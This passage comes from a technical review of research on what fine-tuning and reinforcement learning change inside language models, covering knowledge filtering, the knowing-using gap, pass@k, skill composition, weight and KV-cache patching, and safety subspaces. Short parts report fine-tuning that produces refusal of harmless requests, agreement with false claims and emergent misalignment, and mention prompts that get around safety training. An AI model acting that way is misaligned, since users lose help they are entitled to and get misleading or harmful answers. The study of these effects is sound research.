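If unfamiliar facts cause hallucinations, a developer can remove them before fine-tuning. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues did this with 3,468 conversations in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). A second language model split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got an answer supporting it and at most two got an answer contradicting it. About 79 per cent of the factual claims passed, and the second model rewrote the responses without those that failed.

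The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 36.0 per cent of the claims from the model trained on the original conversations and 56.2 per cent of those from the model trained on the rewritten ones. But the second model refused to answer 252 times, compared with 4 for the first, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The higher percentage therefore came largely from declining to write about obscure people, and is not evidence that training on the rewritten conversations added knowledge.

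A more controlled experiment used three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The sets differed only in what share of the factual claims in their responses were known.

| Known claims in training (%) | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims | Supported claims, share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

The difference in refusals is the most striking result, because the models had seen equally many refusals in training. A likely explanation is that when every training answer contains only facts the model knows, it can learn to refuse whenever it lacks knowledge. If many answers require facts it lacks, its uncertainty no longer predicts a refusal, and it learns to answer regardless. Response length may also have affected the comparison, since responses averaged 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6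 in the last.

These results fit input alignment, though the model learns when to rely on its knowledge as well as how to reach it. They also complicate Ren and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers works better than training on correct ones that conflict with its knowledge. When Becker and colleagues replaced the responses to factual questions with the base model's own, the share of supported claims was 34.0 per cent, slightly below the result for the original conversations. Ren and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong, whereas most claims in these conversations were already known, so there was less conflict to remove.

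### The knowing-using gap

Even when a model has learned a new fact, it may be unable to reason with it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call this the knowing-using gap. They fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The base models knew about 6 per cent or less of these facts. In one example, the model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. To answer it, the model must first identify IGFBP3 as the protein, then recall that mecasermin targets it.

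To see whether the necessary information was somewhere in the network, the experimenters used a form of patching that they call self-patching:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the two-step question.
2. Save the residual stream at one layer, at the tokens of the entity the question starts from ("embryo").
3. Run the same model on the same question again, and insert the saved state at a different layer.
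4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and check the answer.

The procedure adds no information from another model or prompt. If the answer becomes correct, the model already had the information it needed, but in the wrong layer. The table shows accuracy with the pair of layers that worked best.

| Model | Biomedical facts recalled (%) | Two-step, biomedical (%) | With patching (%) | Two-step, academic (%) | With patching (%) |
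|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

Patching multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, but these figures are upper bounds because finding the best layers requires knowing the right answers. Trying many pairs of layers also produces some correct answers by luck. A control that patched in states from unrelated facts raised the three Qwen models' accuracy on the biomedical questions to between 15.0 and 19.4 per cent, so luck explains only a small part of the gain. Even with the best layers, most of the two-step questions remained unsolved in nearly every case.

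The most useful states came from early or late layers and worked when inserted into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact wherever this is easiest, while the circuits for multi-step reasoning sit in the middle layers and don't receive it. During training, the range of layers from which patching worked gradually widened. In some runs, it grew to include the model's normal path, and the model began to answer correctly without patching. In others, it stopped widening before that point. The researchers attribute this to the loss being close to zero once the model can recall the facts, which leaves little to drive further change.

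They turned this diagnosis into a training method by adding a term to the loss for the entity's tokens:

‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle and h_late are the model's own states at a middle and a late layer, and training adjusts only the middle one to match the late one. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two LLaMA models, with no loss of recall. Applying the same term to the tokens before the entity, or to two late layers, helped little or not at all. These results are better evidence for the diagnosis than the patching scores, because they didn't require anyone to choose layers separately while knowing the answers.

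Having the model write out its reasoning step by step is a simpler but partial remedy. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12.4 to 39.0 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent with patching. Writing down the intermediate answer lets the model start the second step again from its first layer. The smallest Qwen model gained only about 5 points. Part of the gap may have little to do with fine-tuning, since language models can also fail at two-step questions about facts from pre-training.

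The gap doesn't fit well with the input alignment account, in which fine-tuning mostly can't add facts and its main effect is to connect inputs to the model's existing computation. Here, fine-tuning added the facts but failed to connect them to the rest of the model's computation. A wrapper would have a similar weakness, because a function that acts near the output can't supply a fact to reasoning in earlier layers. For task vectors, the gap shows that a weight change can teach a model to recite a fact without letting it use that fact for anything else.

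### Counting solutions with many attempts

The dispute about skills is mainly over reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. This training clearly improves models' scores in mathematics and programming. The question is whether it lets a model solve problems the base model could not, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could solve occasionally.

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

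pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each one 5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 40 | 96 |
| After reinforcement learning | 30 | 50 | 50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is six times as good. From 14 attempts onwards, the base model is ahead.

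Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. To check for lucky guesses, they read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, could widen that range.

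*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

The narrowing may occur because training can reward only the solutions it samples. If the base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and training samples eight attempts, there is a 92 per cent chance that all eight fail and the problem provides no reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights. In line with this, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur mostly on problems that the base model rarely solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the crossing of the two curves from a model in which training shifts probability between solution strategies that many problems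 share. In that model, training only reweights strategies the base model already has, so it can't be used to determine whether training could produce a new one.

### Learning when to reason

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a base model should reason well once something triggers the right ability at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building hybrids of base models and "thinking" models, which have learned to reason at length before they answer. They used the thinking model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that produces that behaviour in the base model.

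In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. The hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models when the thinking model came from reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent when it came from distillation. The contrast held when both thinking models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On a set of competition problems, the hybrid recovered 59.8 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning and 14.8 per cent of the gain from distillation.

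The hybrids did worse than the base model when random directions replaced the trained vectors, and they recovered only 20 to 28 per cent of the difference when the categories were chosen at random. The hybrids therefore needed the right vector at the right moment, which fits input alignment better than a single, constant activation shift.

The vectors are a weak point in the argument, however. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model predict the thinking model's next tokens, so they could contain some skill that the base model lacked. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also reflect a failure to find good vectors. On the harder tests, about half of the gain in the two largest models from reinforcement learning remained unexplained.

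In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers instead of adding vectors. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The base model reached 18.4 per cent when it took the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 per cent of positions. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, was alone enough to raise the base model to 13.2 per cent. When the base model started with that word and used its own first choice where the models disagreed, it reached 14.7 per cent, so most of the remaining gain depended on the trained model's choices at those positions.

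This is a stronger version of Lin and colleagues' evidence from changed tokens, because it measures what the changes do. It shows that the base model can carry out most of a solution given the right start and occasional corrections. But the trained model processed the whole text before each correction, and the new skill may lie in a few decisions about how to proceed. The tokens taken from the trained model also nearly doubled the length of the answers.

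### Learning to combine skills

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual functions that transform strings. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to apply unseen pairs of functions in sequence, and the ability extended to longer sequences of functions. It also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

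In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, a task in which they could check every step the model wrote. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. In the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

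The model learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", although no pre-training example did this. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. Training on the model's own successful solutions worked less well, because it also taught the invalid steps in some solutions that succeeded by luck. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it can discourage steps that mostly appear in failures.

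A similar test had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels, with 16 attempts per problem. Before this training, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model also correctly used one kind of shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

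The starting models knew the individual steps and, with a higher token limit, might have solved many of the hard problems slowly. Reinforcement learning added a way to do several known steps at once. These merged steps emerged reliably only when the pre-training data had contained chains of reductions, and a similar number of isolated reductions wasn't enough.

A very low pass@k is also weak evidence that a model lacks a skill altogether. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete it about 60 per cent of the time. The result looks like a new ability, although training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

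Other studies disagree about how much a model needs to have seen before it can learn to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models could learn to chain three to five sub-problems through reinforcement learning, but only if earlier supervised training had included examples that combined two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model knew the individual skills. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills rarely combined them.

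The content of the training problems explains some of the disagreement. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on single problems, and three larger models also improved. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves individual skills more than training on individual skills improves combined tasks. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle learned to use combinations of operations that they hadn't encountered in training, though some structures remained difficult.

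A learned combination has the form g(f(x)), like a wrapper, but the base model already had both functions. Fine-tuning adds the connection that passes f's result to g. The input alignment account could describe this as better access to existing skills, but it would then be hard to refute, since almost any complex skill consists of simpler ones. These studies examined what models write, not their internal connections, so they don't show whether the combination has its own circuit.

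### Results from late 2026

The newest comparisons, both from November 2026, still conflict. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. In *AuXSpec*, a model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do solved more problems than its starting version at every number of attempts up to 256. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3 per cent of the problems, against 85.7 per cent for the starting version. It solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and missed only one that the starting version solved. The gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have narrowed it further. The starting version had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show what the base model could do.

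Training time and the choice of task both seem to matter. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, especially on tasks where the starting model is weak. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a similar effect on a smaller scale. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent when training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, even when the grading ignored format. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had solved none of a family of programming puzzles with 128 attempts solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

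The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities comes from ordinary mathematics, which pre-training data cover extensively and where a base model can already solve many problems some of the time. The clearest evidence that it can add new abilities comes from unfamiliar tasks on which the starting model almost always fails but has some of the component skills. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general rule about whether reinforcement learning can teach new skills.

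## Where in the network the change sits, and whether it can be separated out

The accounts also disagree about where the change is. Testing their claims requires specifying which sense of "small" is meant, because a change to a network can be small in four ways that don't imply one another.

### Four meanings of "small"

A change may be small because it alters few weights, has a low rank, involves few layers or has little effect on activations. Take a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Changing only the numbers on its diagonal alters 0.1 per cent of the weights, but the change has full rank. Adding 0.001 to every number alters all the weights, but the change has a rank of one. Although each weight changes only slightly, every output number rises by 1 if every input number is 1. If half the input numbers are 1 and half are −1, the output doesn't change.

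The wrapper account holds only if the change is confined to a few components, usually in late layers, and hardly affects the activations that contain the old result. The change doesn't have to be low-rank. Input alignment requires the weights that store knowledge to stay mostly the same, but the activations may change a lot, since a query that reaches different knowledge produces different activations. The task vector account requires none of these properties, but each vector must have little effect on how the model handles other tasks' inputs (weight disentanglement). A fixed activation shift requires the effect to be nearly the same for all inputs, but any number of weights can produce it.

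### Which layers change

Supervised fine-tuning seems to change the last layers most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures was how similarly two models arrange the same texts relative to one another, where 1 means an identical arrangement. In OLMo2-32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

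Differences in late-layer activations can come from weight changes in earlier layers, because the residual stream accumulates the changes that each layer makes. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo2-13B, the distance was about 0.05 in early layers and just over 0.10 in the last one. The attention weights thus moved only about twice as far in the last layer as in early ones, and this measure leaves out the feed-forward layers.

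The layers that change most are not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and applied low-rank updates to some of the blocks, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 per cent when they trained only the second block and 28 per cent when they trained all five. OLMo2-1B scored 13.5 per cent when they trained only the last block and 19 per cent when they trained all five. The last layers may therefore change a lot partly as a side effect of being close to the training signal. But the experiment shows where a restricted update works well, and unrestricted fine-tuning may produce its effects elsewhere.

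Where the change appears also depends on the input. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B by finding, for each text, the ten other texts with the most similar activations. On web text, the two versions' sets of ten largely matched at every depth. On prompts that contained instructions, they matched much less in the later layers. This is consistent with fine-tuning mostly leaving the processing of ordinary text unchanged, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. It also fits the earlier finding that chat training leaves little or no constant trace on web text.

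These results may be compatible with reports of changes lower in the network. Wu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made more heads in the lower and middle layers link other words to instruction verbs, and Gupta and colleagues found that much of reinforcement learning's effect on caving came from six middle layers. A small change in early attention can alter what every later layer receives, so the largest differences in activations may appear far from the weights that caused them.

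### Sources and relays

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by copying weights instead of activations. It applies the method to base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using six instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or avoiding commas.

For each instruction, they first computed a direction in the tuned model's residual stream, the average difference between prompts with and without the instruction. Adding this direction to the base model made it follow the instruction more often, most effectively in the middle to late layers. They then copied the weights of one attention head or feed-forward neuron at a time from the tuned model into the base model. If F measures how closely the residual stream points along the direction, a component's score is

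[F(base with the component's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

A score of 1 means that copying one component's weights closes the whole gap. The same score, calculated after copying the component's activation instead, serves as a comparison.

The two methods picked out different components. In the main example, writing in capitals, copying activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. A head's activation in the tuned model already contains the effects of all the changes in earlier layers, so the head can score highly even if its own weights have hardly changed. Disabling a few of the high-scoring heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

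Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are candidate sources of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. This would reconcile the evidence from different layers, and a source before the routing fits input alignment better than a late wrapper. But the early location partly reflects the method, because components after the layer where the researchers measured the direction can't affect the score. They had to identify the later neurons with another measure. The method also tests one component at a time, yet the early neurons seemed to work collectively, since performance collapsed only when the researchers removed a whole group.

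There was no single group of neurons for following instructions. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one instruction, recovery was usually stronger on that instruction than on the other five.

Weight Patching requires a finished fine-tuned model, and examining the starting model is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) report that for new tasks, the neurons that look important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards. They instead fine-tune briefly on 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate, and extrapolate from the small initial change in the weights.

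### Reading the prompt or writing the answer

Researchers can also locate a change by token position. A fine-tuned model may process the prompt differently, or differ only while writing the answer. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. In a standard transformer, this cache is the only way earlier tokens influence later ones.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had each starting model write answers using the cache computed by its fine-tuned version, then did the reverse. They tested 12 behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, all of which were already instruction-tuned.

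Most of the stylistic habits, including answering in German and refusing harmless requests, transferred to the starting model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Agreeing with false claims also transferred, as did much of the emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The starting model gave none by itself, but it gave them 4.8 per cent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. Much of the effect came from a few positions, mainly tokens of the system prompt and chat format that were identical in every training example.

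The cache mostly didn't transfer skills. With it, the starting models still couldn't extract data records or translate requests into a formal notation, and they only partly gained the ability to write out the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words. For these tasks, the model needed the fine-tuned weights while it was writing, much as the model in Nief and colleagues' experiment needed them at the last token before the answer to recall invented film facts.

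The models could already produce the habits without any training, given a suitable prompt. For such behaviour, the results fit input alignment or an activation shift, because fine-tuning changed how the model processed the prompt and the existing weights then produced the behaviour. These explanations fit less well for skills the model lacked.

Even for a simple habit, the location of the change also depends on the learning rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank training to answer in German had no effect at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or lower when the fine-tuned model used the starting model's cache. With that cache, the model still answered in German 64 per cent of the time after training at 10⁻⁴, and 86 per cent of the time after training at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve at learning rates about eight times lower. Training at a higher learning rate therefore makes the behaviour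 depend less on how the model processed the prompt.

### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, including DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. They found that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model contributed little to this. They attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the models would already generate.

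The change affected few weights, but it was spread almost evenly across the layers, and the updates to the matrices had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. When the researchers repeated the training and let only those weights change, the new model matched or outperformed the one from the first run. They had to complete the first run to identify those weights.

Many of the "unchanged" weights may have changed too little for the number format to record. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 leaves wider gaps between large numbers than between small ones, so a fixed threshold for "unchanged" is unreliable. Near 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. A training step of 0.000003, typical in reinforcement learning, is lost when the software rounds the weight to bfloat16. If the software also keeps a more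 precise copy of the weight, the bfloat16 version changes only after about 40 such steps in the same direction.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues still found a large difference between the training methods when they used a test suited to the format. The table compares each trained model with the model its training started from.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6 |
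| Qwen3-8B base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-14B base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3 |

Across all the models examined, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when the learning rate was raised. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise finds that the gradients are dense and that rounding erases most of the small updates they produce. The sparsity is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning selects a separate subnetwork to update.

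The recorded changes tend to fall in the same places, which rounding doesn't explain. Five training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model used different data and methods, but in one layer the sets of weights they changed had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix. The overlap expected by chance was 0.37 to 0.47. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the starting model, which steers reinforcement learning away from the strongest directions of each weight matrix. Supervised fine-tuning changes those directions more.

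*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most updates from reinforcement learning fall in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly. *Sparsity Curse* also finds that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning are almost orthogonal. Two such models can still change many of the same weights, so an overlap in which weights change doesn't imply a shared task vector. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) affect the same two weights but are orthogonal.

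### Low rank and full rank

A low-rank update is easy to separate from the base weights, since developers can store it in its own file and remove it, but its effect isn't necessarily small. To compare matrices before and after training, researchers can break each one into a sum of rank-one terms, ordered by strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that low-rank training adds strong terms whose directions resemble none of the original ones, while full fine-tuning largely preserves the original directions. They call the added terms intruder dimensions and link them to the model forgetting what it learned in pre-training.

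*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains the difference with a threshold for each layer. An intruder appears when the update's strength along its main direction exceeds that threshold. The paper's formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82 per cent of the layers tested. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over many directions, so it stays far below the threshold in every layer. A lower-rank update can therefore disturb a matrix's main directions more than full fine-tuning does.

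A distinct component in a low-rank model may therefore come from the training method rather than being a wrapper that fine-tuning generally forms.

### Splitting each layer's output

Another approach separates the contribution of fine-tuning while the model runs. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, give the fine-tuned model's state x_ℓ at each layer to both versions of that layer. If P_ℓ is the output of the pre-trained layer and F_ℓ that of the fine-tuned one, then

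x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + P_ℓ(x_ℓ) + [F_ℓ(x_ℓ) − P_ℓ(x_ℓ)]

The term in brackets is the fine-tuning part. TuCo (for "tuning contribution") adds up each part over all the layers at the last token and compares their sizes:

TuCo = size of fine-tuning sum / (size of pre-training sum + size of fine-tuning sum)

The researchers also multiplied the fine-tuning part by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 to see whether it controls behaviour. Increasing it by 25 per cent made Llama 2 13B agree with Christian beliefs 24 per cent more. Choosing the best factor for each subject raised average MMLU scores by about 1 to 2.7 per cent, depending on the model. TuCo was lower on web text than on chats, and the difference was clear in eight of nine models. This agrees with the comparison of Gemma-2-9B's late layers. TuCo also tended to be lower on prompts that got around safety training.

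The split is exact for any two models of the same shape, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning added a separate component. The pre-training part also contains indirect effects of fine-tuning. If an early layer shifts the state slightly and the old layers then retrieve different knowledge, TuCo counts the retrieval as pre-training, although it would not have happened without fine-tuning. TuCo would therefore tend to understate the kind of change that input alignment describes.

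### Looking for a safety subspace

The strongest evidence against a separable component comes from safety training. If the effects of this training were confined to a few distinct directions, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

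They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest k directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Next they fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. If Δ is the resulting weight change and P projects onto the candidate subspace, the share of the change inside it is

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The share of the change inside the candidate subspace was about the same for useful and harmful training, and about the same as for random subspaces of equal size. But the part inside the candidate subspace affected behaviour more than an equally large part inside a random one. This held for both useful and harmful training, so any change along these directions seems to have a strong effect.

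The researchers then trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 74 to 81 per cent, and its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.30 to 1.96. Removing the part of the change inside the candidate subspace lowered both scores. Accuracy fell faster than it did when the researchers removed random directions, but harmfulness did not.

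A safety subspace might still lie somewhere else, so they also compared the changes directly. For each one, they kept enough of the strongest directions to account for a given share of its size. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain k₁ and k₂ such directions, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Two sets of ten directions score 0.5 if they share five directions and are otherwise orthogonal. Harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment, although it should overlap most with alignment because both affect safety. This comparison is not quite fair, because the harmful and mathematics training started from the same aligned model, whereas alignment started from the base model. The shared starting point could produce some of the overlap. The results from the projections don't have this problem.

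When Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations, they found that two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with harmless prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models, but overlap between subspaces can't establish this. Suppose all harmful prompts have an activation of 1 along some direction and all harmless ones have −1. Both sets then span the same line, so their overlap is perfect, yet a linear probe can tell them apart. The finding is therefore compatible with the separate clusters that Jain, Lubana and colleagues found for safe and unsafe requests.

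The study also leaves open whether safety training adds a component that depends on the input, because the projections limit what a weight change can write to a layer's output but not which inputs trigger it. In a rank-one update b(a · x), mathematics training might also use the output direction b, while the input direction a responds only to dangerous requests. Removing b would then damage both mathematics and safety, even though the update acts only on dangerous requests. The term that safety training added in the artificial-language study of refusals behaved somewhat like this.

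A non-linear component could also be specific to safety without having its own direction, for instance if it became active only when several ordinary features occurred together. To find either kind, researchers would have to compare when the changes take effect as well as which directions they use.
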